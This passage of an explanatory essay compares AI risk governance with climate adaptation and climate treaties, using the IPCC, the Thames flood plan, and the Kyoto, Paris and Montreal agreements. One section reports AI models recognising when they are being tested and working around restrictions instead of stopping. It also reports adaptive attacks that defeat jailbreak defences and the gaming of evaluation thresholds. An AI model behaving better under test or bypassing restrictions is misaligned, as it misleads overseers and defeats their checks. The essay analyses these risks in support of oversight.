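The 2026 safety report was written by people who know the arguments about slow harm well, including Kasirzadeh, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud (who both co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*) and their critic Tom Davidson. But only about 12 of its 51 pages on specific risks cover what it classes as systemic risks, namely effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. Like a compute threshold, its focus on the most capable systems also overlooks cheap but widely used models.

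The UN panel is better placed to notice such harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers jobs, education, elections, human rights, the environment and the concentration of power. It warns that AI could gradually weaken people's shared ability to tell truth from falsehood. It also makes some connections between sectors. For instance, if AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, governments that rely on taxing wages could lose revenue.

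However, the panel admits that existing studies provide snapshots of AI's effects on people and society, "not the cumulative trajectory". Researchers also know little about how individual conversations with AI add up to changes in a whole society. The report divides its findings into seven subject areas, but the kind of harm Kasirzadeh describes grows through interactions between areas, as when unemployment weakens the government that has to respond to a cyberattack. None of the thematic briefs the panel has announced so far is about these interactions.

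The General Assembly also barred the panel from considering military uses of AI, so the panel cannot study chains of harm that lead to war. The 2040 story ends in war, as do some of the pathways that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen proposed.

A body that reviews research can assess only what someone has measured. Charles Keeling began measuring CO2 in Hawaii in 1958, thirty years before the IPCC was founded, so the panel had his data to use. The UN panel on AI recommends that national statistics offices similarly track AI's effects on jobs, wages and trade, using data from the companies. These statistics would have to cover many countries, because findings differ between them. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment or wages. Most of the evidence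 comes from rich countries, although most workers live elsewhere.

AI researchers also depend on AI companies for information more than climate scientists depend on oil companies. Anyone with the right instrument can measure CO2 in the air without an oil company's help. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, AI developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share.

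### Modelling the risks

Besides measurements, the IPCC relies on models that calculate what would happen under different emissions scenarios. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., September 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to build models of AI risk. Companies have a practical reason to want this settled, because the code of practice for the EU's AI Act calls for "state of the art" risk modelling and nobody has agreed on what that is.

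Most approaches start with a scenario, divide it into steps and estimate the probability of each. The method goes back to a 1975 study of American nuclear power stations, which broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures whose probabilities engineers could estimate. Suppose that a cyberattack has three steps, and that attackers succeed at each step half the time. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds in

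0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5 per cent

of attempts. But the 50 per cent could be an average. Perhaps half the attackers are experts who succeed at each step 90 per cent of the time, and the rest are beginners who succeed 10 per cent of the time. The whole attack then succeeds in

(0.9³ + 0.1³) / 2 = 36.5 per cent

of attempts, almost three times as often. A Bayesian network, a model in which the probability of one event can depend on others, can include the attacker's skill as a common cause. It can also show what AI might change. If AI made every beginner as good as an expert, 73 per cent of attacks would succeed.

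The experts at the workshop were frank about the weaknesses of such models. Engineers can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but there are no records of AI catastrophes. Researchers can check parts of a model, for example by testing how much AI helps beginners at hacking. Even if every part were right, the total risk estimate would probably be too low, because nobody can list all the ways a disaster might happen. Adding detail doesn't necessarily help, since each extra step needs another number that somebody may have to guess.

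Some of the experts wanted to ask language models for these estimates, because few people understand both AI and, say, cyberattacks. This might save time and money, but the estimates would come from the kind of system whose dangers the risk model is meant to assess.

Jackson and colleagues limit their paper to deliberate misuse and some forms of loss of control, and leave out job losses and bias. A model of accumulative harm would be harder to build than the cyberattack example because it would have to represent how the probabilities change over the years as institutions weaken or recover, and how one kind of harm affects another.

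The workshop also discussed an IPCC for AI. The idea appealed because several teams could build models independently while a central body compared the results and explained them to governments. But participants thought the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates, and that it had tended to understate the pace of climate change. An AI version would also face pressure from companies and from countries competing to lead in AI. A smaller body could work faster but might struggle to win governments' trust or obtain confidential data. Jackson and colleagues conclude that protecting such a body from pressure while keeping participation broad is as much a political problem as a technical one.

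### How quickly a report goes out of date

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides one measure of how fast AI is improving. In March 2026, the company's AI agents completed an estimated 23 per cent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they completed 46 per cent, without help. Progress was uneven across types of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents still failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for running finished models.

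A success rate cannot keep doubling, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. The odds of success are easier to project. They rose by a factor of 2.9, from 0.30 (23:77) to 0.85 (46:54). If they rose by the same factor over the next seven months, the agents would complete 71 per cent of such tasks in May 2027, when governments meet for the second Global Dialogue. Two measurements are a weak basis for a forecast, and the figures depend on which tasks researchers choose to give the agents. If the tasks are harder than before, the agents have improved by more than the rise in their success rate indicates.

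*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures something closer to scientific judgement. It compares how well 20 AI models and 24 human researchers designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight AI research problems. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. This kind of efficiency has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. At the current rate, it would increase 16-fold between one yearly report and the next.

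The table compares these rates with the UN panel's figures for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. One study found that this length was doubling every four to seven months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (research judgement since December 2025) | 4 times | 16 times | 256 times |
| 4 months (software tasks, fast estimate) | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
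| 7 months (software tasks, slow estimate) | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 14 months (research judgement before December 2025) | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |

The evidence in a report is also older than the report. If authors stop collecting evidence two months before they publish, their newest evidence will be 14 months old when the next yearly edition comes out. If the quantity they measured doubles every three months, it will have grown about 25-fold by then. Publishing every six months would reduce this to about 6-fold. Over a seven-year IPCC cycle, the factor would exceed 200 million, which mainly shows that nobody can extrapolate the trend that far.

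The 16-fold figure describes one ability, so it does not mean that AI becomes 16 times more dangerous each year. *TasteVal* uses small problems with answers that are easy to check. The models did not have to decide which problems were worth studying, and they made progress by refining known methods rather than through new ideas. But Jaffe and Sherburn may have underestimated the models, since the best agent cost only about a thirtieth as much as the human experts.

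A yearly report can easily come too late for a decision about a particular AI model. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop generally agreed that modellers should revise risk models when the evidence changes, not only on fixed dates. The release of a much more capable AI model, for example, or a new kind of attack could justify a revision. This would especially suit the decisive pathway, where a single new ability might matter a great deal.

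### Slower than the technology

Accumulative harm depends less on what the newest model can do than on how people and organisations use AI, which usually changes more slowly than the models do. The UN panel separates the invention of a technology from access to it, its adoption by firms, its spread through the economy and its economic effects. Factories had electricity for decades before it clearly made them more productive, because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. The gains from computers were similarly delayed, and those from AI may be too, since firms have to retrain staff and reorganise their data and work before they benefit much.

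The decline in call centre employment has been slow by this standard, at about 2 per cent a year, even though chatbots improved enormously over that time. A yearly report could easily follow such a change, and one every few years might be enough. A slower assessment would also let its authors wait for better data, check whether an early effect lasted and include countries where evidence takes longer to collect.

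But AI may spread faster than electricity did. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of the leading AI systems in their February report, and by July the UN panel estimated that over a billion people were using conversational AI each week. Using a chatbot is easier than reorganising a company, but new companies can build their work around AI from the start. An agent that can use ordinary software may also fit into an existing office with few changes.

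Quick decisions can also have slow effects. A company can stop hiring trainees in a week. If this leads to a shortage of experienced staff ten years later, an assessment that accurately measures the shortage then will come too late to prevent it. Bengio and colleagues and the UN panel both call this problem the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose the wrong policy, while those that wait for good evidence may miss the chance to act.

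Climate scientists partly make up for the IPCC's slowness with yearly updates like that of Forster and colleagues. AI researchers could similarly publish frequent updates on capabilities while measuring the social effects in the same way for decades. It is a bad sign that the safety report covered privacy and bias in its 2025 edition but not in its 2026 edition, because nobody can use the two to see whether those problems are getting worse. A report on the same questions every five years would be more useful for detecting a harm that takes twenty years to build up than a yearly report whose questions change.

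## Adaptation, the Thames flood plan and hazards that respond

Nobody knows how high the sea will be in London in 2100, but a new flood barrier takes decades to plan and build, so engineers can't wait to find out. London uses an adaptation pathway, a plan that sets in advance which measurements will lead to which decisions. Some researchers want societies to adapt to AI in a similar way. But unlike the sea, criminals and possibly AI systems react to the defences people build against them.

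### Which sea level triggers which decision

The Thames Barrier, a row of ten steel gates across the river at Woolwich in east London, has operated since 1982. It works with 330 kilometres of walls and embankments, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. Crews close the gates when they expect a storm tide, so the walls upstream only have to hold back ordinary high tides. The walls downstream are higher because they have to hold back storm tides as well.

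The Environment Agency, the public body in charge of flood defence in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists the thresholds that trigger each stage of the plan. The deadlines in the table are the agency's current estimates of when the water will reach those thresholds.

| Work | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream defences by 0.3 to 0.6 m | Extreme water level at Southend, at the river's mouth, passes 5.24 m | 2040 |
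| Raise some upstream defences by 0.5 m | Barrier closes 50 times a year on average | 2050 |
| Upgrade or replace the barrier, and raise downstream defences by another 1 to 1.5 m | Extreme water level at the barrier passes 6.5 m | 2070 |
| Raise some upstream defences by another 0.5 m | Barrier again closes 50 times a year on average | 2090 |

The extreme water level is the height that the water has a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching in any one year. Closures are limited to 50 because crews can't maintain gates that are constantly in use. Raising the upstream walls lets the agency leave the gates open on higher tides, so the barrier closes less often and lasts longer.

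The heights in the plan stay the same whatever happens to the climate, and only the dates move. Planners can work out how long they may wait before starting on a project:

waiting time = (threshold − present level) ÷ rate of rise − time needed to build

Suppose the water is 30 centimetres below a threshold, and the work that must be finished before it gets there takes 30 years. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), a review of the plan's first decade, reports that the sea at Southend rose by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate the water would take 83 years to reach the threshold, so planners could wait 53 years before starting. At 10 millimetres a year they would have to start today, and at 15 they would already be ten years late.

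The agency checks ten indicators every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten years. The indicators include sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, the number of people and homes at risk, and public attitudes to flooding. If the sea rises faster than expected, the agency can bring a deadline forward or switch to a different pathway. It could improve the present barrier, let storm tides spill onto four marshes, or build a new barrier further downstream.

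To keep these choices open, the agency needs rights to the land for every option until it picks one, and many other people want to build along the estuary.

### What the reviews changed

The latest full review, summarised in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, moved the deadline for raising the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050. It also moved the decision about the barrier's future from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. The 2012 plan had favoured two options, upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. When the agency recalculated the costs and benefits, it found much less difference between the options, so it kept all of them under consideration.

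Even these dates may be too late. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. According to The Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site summarising the story, a new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build. If it does, a barrier needed by 2055 would have required a decision in 2025, fifteen years before the official deadline.

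Officials say frequent closures are causing wear on the Thames Barrier. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports that engineers expected to close it two or three times a year, but that the average since the mid-2000s has been six or seven. In the wet winter of 2013–14 it closed 50 times, mostly to keep the tide out so that swollen rivers had room to drain. To reduce wear on the gates, the Environment Agency plans to stop using them against smaller river floods, which will increase the risk in parts of west London unless those areas get other protection.

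The Financial Times also reported that closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. That would cross the threshold for raising the upstream walls fifteen years before they are due to be ready. Rosanes writes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that some officials doubt the work is feasible, because so many private landowners would have to take part.

These are officials' views reported in a newspaper, and the agency says only that it is assessing its options. But these views reveal a weakness of adaptation pathways, which is that monitoring can work as intended and still give less warning than the builders need.

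### Limits to adaptation and maladaptation

The IPCC distinguishes soft limits to adaptation from hard ones. At a soft limit, a solution exists but people lack the money, land or political agreement to use it, which may be true of London's upstream walls. At a hard limit, no solution exists. For example, coral can't survive in water that stays too hot, and an island without fresh groundwater may become uninhabitable.

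London is a long way from a hard limit, though the options get less attractive. The Environment Agency thinks raising the upstream walls a third time would change the riverside too much. It expects to need a barrier with locks for ships by 2120, because the gates will have to close on many ordinary high tides. Much later, engineers might have to shut the tide out permanently. According to presentation notes from Climate London (2021), the plan covers more than 4 metres of sea-level rise, compared with the roughly 20 metres that 5 °C of warming could eventually bring.

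The plan does not protect everyone equally. On the marshes of the outer estuary, the agency will keep most defences at their present height and accept more flooding, because higher walls would benefit very few properties.

Adaptation can also leave people worse off, which climate researchers call maladaptation. In Bangladesh, for example, engineers began building embankments around low islands in the Ganges–Brahmaputra delta in the 1960s to keep salt water off the rice fields. The embankments also kept out the silt that the tides used to deposit. Leslie Auerbach and colleagues reported in 2015 that the land on one embanked island was 1 to 1.5 metres lower than the nearby mangrove forest, which still flooded naturally. After Cyclone Aila broke through the embankment in 2009, the tides covered parts of the island for up to two years and left tens of centimetres of new silt, as much as the land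 would normally gain in decades.

The engineers were trying to grow more food, not to adapt to climate change, but a sea wall built for climate reasons would have the same effect. The embankments worked for decades, so farmers had little reason to notice that each dry year made a future breach more dangerous. Russia's 2010 export ban also worsened the shock that prompted it, but within weeks.

### Adaptation as surrender

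For years, many climate campaigners didn't want to talk about adaptation. In *Earth in the Balance* (1992), Al Gore, soon to be US vice-president, called the belief that people could adapt to almost anything "a kind of laziness". Campaigners feared that governments would use sea walls and drought-resistant crops as an excuse to keep burning coal. They also thought it unfair to ask poor countries to adjust to a problem that rich ones had caused.

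The second argument eventually worked in favour of adaptation, because poor countries were already suffering and wanted help. This had changed Gore's mind by 2008. In 2007, Roger Pielke and three co-authors had criticised the silence about adaptation in a *Nature* commentary, *Lifting the taboo on adaptation*. They pointed out that past emissions had made further warming unavoidable, and that losses were growing largely because more people lived in exposed places. Cutting emissions would do little about either for decades.

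Governments still spend much less on adaptation than on mitigation. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, estimated that adaptation received about 5 per cent of all climate finance in 2021 and 2022. An often-quoted OECD estimate of 27 per cent covers only the climate finance that rich countries provide or mobilise for developing ones.

The campaigners' fear was reasonable, and it applies to AI too. An AI company has an interest in adaptation, because hospitals, schools and power companies would pay for most of it. But refusing to prepare doesn't force anyone to build safer systems, just as London would not have reduced the world's emissions by neglecting its flood walls.

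### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction between mitigation and adaptation to AI. It likens mitigation to "capability-modifying interventions", which affect what AI systems can do and who has access to them, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or offering it only through a company's own servers. Adaptation takes the available systems as given and reduces the harm they do.

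Bernardi and colleagues expect control at the source to become harder as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. A rule that covered every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually apply to private individuals, which they consider both impractical and undesirable. Some developers also release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from others. Restrictions can also block legitimate uses, since a model without information about viruses is no use to medical students.

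They divide adaptation into three kinds according to where it interrupts the path to harm. Their example of terrorists who use AI to attack a power grid shows the difference:

- **Avoidance** makes the attack less likely. Governments can agree to prosecute the attackers, and network operators can get better at spotting intruders early.
- **Defence** makes the attack less likely to succeed. Operators can use AI to find and fix flaws in their software, and warn one another about attacks under way.
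- **Remedy** limits the damage once the power is off. Hospitals can keep backup generators, and cities can practise restarting the grid.

The effects multiply, so if three measures each halve the risk at their own stage, the expected damage falls to an eighth. This assumes that the measures fail independently, which they may not if they all need the same computer network.

Remedies matter most to the accumulative hypothesis, in which the final shock is fatal only because society can no longer organise a recovery.

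Defence has since made the clearest progress. Bernardi and colleagues mentioned a contest in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, invited teams to build AI systems that repair software without human help. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The organisers arranged for the finalists to release their systems as free software, so anyone can use them, including people looking for flaws to exploit.

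Other work is at an earlier stage. In 2024 the British government announced £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI risks. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) builds on Bernardi and colleagues' approach and proposes indicators of how well a society could cope with shocks from AI. Once there was enough data to show a trend, these indicators would serve the same purpose for AI as the ten Thames indicators do for flooding.

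Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting by identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. They acknowledge that identifying risks is harder for AI than for climate change or smoking, because AI often contributes to harm only indirectly. Even with smoking, societies took decades to do much about it after learning that it was deadly.

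Another of their examples is a gradual loss of control, in which companies, ministries and armies leave more and more important decisions to AI. They suggest that government agencies could remove harmful AI systems from critical roles, much as competition authorities break up monopolies. This would require people who could still do the work and an agency that didn't depend on the same systems. If the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* is right, both would be disappearing as AI took over more decisions, whereas flooding doesn't reduce the Environment Agency's ability to build flood walls.

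### Resilience as the main response

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement control over AI systems. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) go further, arguing that governments should make resilience their central strategy, even against catastrophic risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from a disagreement among experts that they don't expect evidence to resolve. Some people fear a superintelligence that escapes control, while others, including the two of them, worry more about what people will do with AI. Compromise doesn't work, because some policies reduce one danger and increase the other. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave thousands of products dependent on the same models. Governments can't use probabilities to decide between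 the two views either, since nobody has a sound basis for calculating them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that do some good whichever side is right.

Many of their proposals meet that standard, including strengthening the free press, hiring technical experts into government, protecting whistleblowers and helping software developers adopt AI for defence. Limiting access to dangerous biological materials would hinder a terrorist whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a library. They admit that one group of proposals, which includes encouraging openly available models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

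They reject attempts to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI (nonproliferation) because the knowledge needed to build it is already widespread, costs keep falling, and enforcement would become increasingly intrusive. They also think nonproliferation makes societies brittle, since a country that depends on nobody stealing a particular model is no longer safe after a single theft.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, disagrees with much of this. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy and that people can keep it under control without first ensuring its goals match theirs. Both points matter for resilience because a society needs time to adapt, and it can recover from a shock only if it is still able to act afterwards.

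In climate terms, the disagreement is about where the hard limits to adaptation lie. Backup generators and independent newspapers would help with nearly all the harms on the accumulative pathway, but they would do little against a system that could seize control of a country, just as no sea wall would save London from a rise of 20 metres. Narayanan and Kapoor think that scenario is too speculative to justify heavy restrictions. Someone who gives it even a few per cent chance could accept nearly all of their proposals and still want controls at the source.

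Some people who care mainly about national power also support resilience. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), Brian Jackson of the American research organisation RAND argues that a competitive national AI strategy needs resilience at its core. But governments have been slow to pay for it. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this reluctance in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. One reason may be the long delay between spending and benefit. A minister who approved a £20 billion Thames barrier today would spend the money now, but the barrier might not prove its worth until 2055.

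### A hazard that looks for the gap

A flood wall that holds back 99 per cent of storm tides this year will hold back about the same share next year, apart from the effects of wear and slow sea-level rise, because storm tides don't adapt to the wall. People may change their behaviour because of it.

Attackers respond to defences. Suppose criminals have ten ways to misuse a model and try each equally often. A company blocks nine of them, so 90 per cent of attempts fail. If the criminals then learn which method still works, all their attempts may succeed, even though the defence has not changed.

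Tests of real safeguards have had similar results. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues examined twelve published defences against attempts to trick language models into breaking their rules. The original tests had used attackers who didn't know what defence they were facing, and most had found that hardly any attacks succeeded. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, it got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time.

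Defence is still useful, because finding the tenth method takes skill and time, and many criminals will give up or choose an easier crime. The adaptive attacks came from experts who wanted to succeed. But unlike the builder of a sea wall, a defender has to assume that protection will weaken once people have studied it.

AI systems may also respond to the people checking them. OpenAI's system card (safety document) for GPT-6.2 Astra, a model released in November 2026, reports more signs that the model knew when it was being tested, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead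 of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Neither finding shows that a system was plotting against its developer. A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. An agent that works around an obstacle may simply be trying to finish its task, but a restriction is useful only if the system treats it as a reason to stop.

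### What happens to trigger points

The Thames plan relies on gauges that give the same reading whether or not anyone is watching. If an AI model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test results can overstate how well it behaves the rest of the time.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real tasks but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises 80 per cent of tests. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 1 per cent of tests. The next model misbehaves in 8 per cent of real tasks and recognises 95 per cent of tests, so testers see 0.4 per cent. Misbehaviour in real tasks has risen by more than half, but testers see less than half as much of it. A government that had promised to act when tests showed 2 per cent would not act on either model.

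Human attackers can distort the figures in a similar way. When a company counts the misuse it blocks, a falling number may mean that criminals have given up, or that they have found a method the company can't see. Climate scientists' statistical early-warning signals have the same weakness, because anyone using them has to assume that nothing in the system is trying to look normal.

Publishing the threshold creates a further problem for AI regulation. A developer that knows which test result will trigger expensive safety rules has a reason to stay just below it, perhaps by training the model on similar tests. The Environment Agency doesn't have this problem when it announces that it will act once the water at the barrier passes 6.5 metres, because the announcement doesn't affect the water level. A secret AI threshold would be harder to manipulate, but companies could not plan for it and the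 public could not check whether regulators had acted as promised.

Criminals and AI models have little control over some measurements, such as how long a hospital takes to restore its records after an attack, or how many towns could restart their power supply without outside help. These figures measure vulnerability and response rather than the hazard, and a government could set triggers on them. For instance, the government would have to invest in backups if the average hospital needed more than three days to recover. Such a trigger would work whether the cause was an accident, ordinary crime or AI, but it would give no warning of a new danger that had not yet caused damage.

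Where regulators need to measure the hazard, they can compare test results with records of real use, change the tests often and keep some of them private. They can also act before the measured hazard reaches the level that worries them. The Thames plan's safety margin covers uncertainty about the climate and the time needed to build. A margin for AI would also have to cover the possibility that tests understate the hazard, and nobody yet knows how large that error is.

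### A hazard people can change

AI's ability to respond can also help the defenders. A developer can retrain a model, limit what it has access to or withdraw it, and the change reaches every user of the company's service at once, though not copies that people have already downloaded. Flood planners can't make North Sea storms smaller, and even rapid cuts in emissions would barely affect sea level for decades.

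AI can also strengthen defences. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that automated searches for software flaws tend to favour defenders. A developer can find and fix flaws in its program before releasing it, so an attacker has to find one the developer missed. Bernardi and colleagues add that the most capable systems usually exist for some time before equally good ones are widely available. If defenders can use the most capable systems first, they can fix flaws that attackers can't yet find.

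The value of such a head start depends on how quickly people install the repairs. Suppose defenders are six months ahead. If half of the remaining vulnerable organisations install the repair each month, fewer than 2 per cent are still exposed when the attackers catch up. If it takes six months for half of them to install it, half are still exposed. Large technology companies can often update within days, but a small water company with old control systems may take years, so the benefit could be smallest where an attack would do most harm.

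Relying on AI for defence could also become maladaptive. If a hospital leaves its computer security to AI for ten years, it may end up with nobody who can do the work without it, much as the land behind the Bangladeshi embankments sank while the embankments held. Regular drills with the AI switched off would reveal the loss of skills while someone could still train the others.

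## International agreements from Kyoto to the AI summits

A city can protect itself with flood walls, but stopping the sea from rising requires many countries to cut their emissions. Governments have negotiated over emissions since the early 1990s. Environmental treaties offer three different models for an agreement on AI. The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits for rich countries, while the Paris Agreement lets every country write its own pledge. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, phased out particular chemicals and penalised countries that refused to join.

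### Acting before the evidence is complete

Kyoto and Paris both build on the UNFCCC, the 1992 climate convention. Under its precautionary clause, "lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason for postponing" measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Under the same clause, these measures should be cost-effective.

Because the clause covers the threat as a whole, it avoids Vredenburgh's problem of the regulator who judges each small contribution separately. But it doesn't settle how much anyone has to cut emissions or who pays, and they have kept growing long after most governments accepted the science. A similar clause might make more difference for AI, at least at first, because uncertainty about the danger is still one of the main arguments against acting.

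### Kyoto's binding targets

At Kyoto in 1997, industrialised countries agreed to cut their combined emissions to an average of about 5 per cent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. Each had its own target. Germany accepted a cut of 21 per cent, while some poorer members of the group could increase their emissions. Developing countries, including China, had no targets, on the principle that the countries most responsible for the problem should act first. A country that found its target too expensive could buy emission rights from another or pay for cuts in the developing world.

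Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, checked the final figures and found that every country still bound by a Kyoto target had complied. Of the 36 countries that took part fully, only nine had emitted more than they promised, and those nine made up the difference with credits. *After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) nevertheless repeats the common belief that many countries missed their targets.

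Together these countries beat their target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year, but about 2.2 billion of that was "hot air". The economies of Russia and its neighbours had collapsed after 1990, so their emissions were far below the limits before anyone tried to reduce them. The United States never ratified the protocol and Canada withdrew. Shishlov and colleagues estimate that including those two would have reduced the surplus by another 1 billion tonnes. Neither factor alone would have turned success into failure, but if the estimates can simply be added, the two together would have:

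2.4 − 2.2 − 1.0 = −0.8 billion tonnes a year.

Kyoto's effect is harder to judge, because nobody can observe the same countries without the treaty. The economist Nada Maamoun estimated what their emissions would have been and concluded that Kyoto had lowered them by about 7 per cent, according to Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*. Almer and Winkler's *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* used a similar method and found "very little evidence" that the treaty had reduced the emissions of the largest emitters with targets. In Climate Foresight's *Success or failure?*, Winkler suggests that the group reached its overall target mostly by coincidence. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Maamoun's figure covers all the countries that ratified, and smaller emitters may have responded more.

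In *Climate Change Governance*, Green attributes Kyoto's failure largely to the exemption of developing countries from binding emissions targets. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining a treaty with such an exemption. The exemption became hard to defend after China overtook the United States as the largest emitter in 2007, two years after Kyoto came into force. Canada withdrew in 2011, when it was clearly going to miss its target. Japan, Russia and New Zealand refused new targets for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that made those targets binding came into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended.

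### Paris and the national pledges

The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires every country to submit a pledge and update it every five years, and each new pledge is supposed to be stronger than the last. Submission is legally binding, but countries choose what to pledge and face no penalty for falling short. Green compares the design to a "choose your own adventure" book.

This solved Kyoto's problem with participation, and the yearly reports of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) show that the outlook has improved since. When governments adopted the agreement, pledges implied 3 to 3.5 °C of warming by 2100, according to UNEP's *The world is likely to exceed a key global warming target soon* (2025). Pledges now imply 2.6 °C and current policies imply 2.8 °C, according to ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026). Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by 1.7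 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. If they had kept growing at the earlier rate, they would have been about 8 per cent higher in 2025.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the agreement. Solar and wind power became much cheaper, and companies would have bought them without a treaty. But national targets also created some of the demand that made them cheap. The pledges are also far too weak. If countries kept all of them, emissions would fall by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but keeping the overshoot of 1.5 °C as small as possible would require a cut of 45 per cent.

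The Paris Agreement also cannot prevent a country from leaving. The United States left for the second time on 27 January 2026, and its exit from the UNFCCC is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The UNEP 2026 report's lead author expects the change in US policy to add about 0.1 °C of warming by 2100. US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, about 70 per cent of the combined increase in all the countries where emissions grew. Harlan (2026), in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress*, attributes the rise partly to a cold winter and partly to new AI data centres.

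A further weakness of the UNFCCC's yearly conferences (COPs) is that they decide by consensus, because governments never agreed on voting rules. COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, was the longest ever and still ended without its main political statement. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft that lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), written for an advocacy network, blames the EU and reports that many developing countries would have accepted the text. Delegates agreed on 36 other items (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*), and about 80 countries signed a separate pledge on electrification.

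Consensus gets much harder as the number of countries grows. If each country independently has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, ten countries will all accept it 90 per cent of the time. The UNFCCC has 198 parties, and all of them would accept it only 14 per cent of the time.

### Montreal's phase-out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has been the most successful of the three, and it dealt with a harm that accumulates. CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, stay in the air for roughly 50 to 100 years and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later revisions ended almost all production in rich countries by 1996 and in developing ones by 2010. Countries have now phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls. The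 ozone layer over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level around 2066. Because CFCs also trap heat, the Montreal Protocol has probably prevented more warming than Kyoto.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules mattered too, alongside the scientific consensus, substitutes and financial help that Grey and Segerie credit. Members may not trade CFCs with non-members, and they agreed to stop importing products containing CFCs from those countries. Suppose a country saves $100 million a year by continuing to use CFCs and earns $300 million a year by exporting refrigerators made with them. If members make up a tenth of its export market, staying outside the treaty costs it only $30 million a year. Once they make up more than a third, it is better off joining. Each new member therefore gives the remaining countries more reason to join.

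The treaty is also easy to tighten. If members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical, and the change binds every member without new ratification. Scientists can detect violations by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

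### From Bletchley to Geneva

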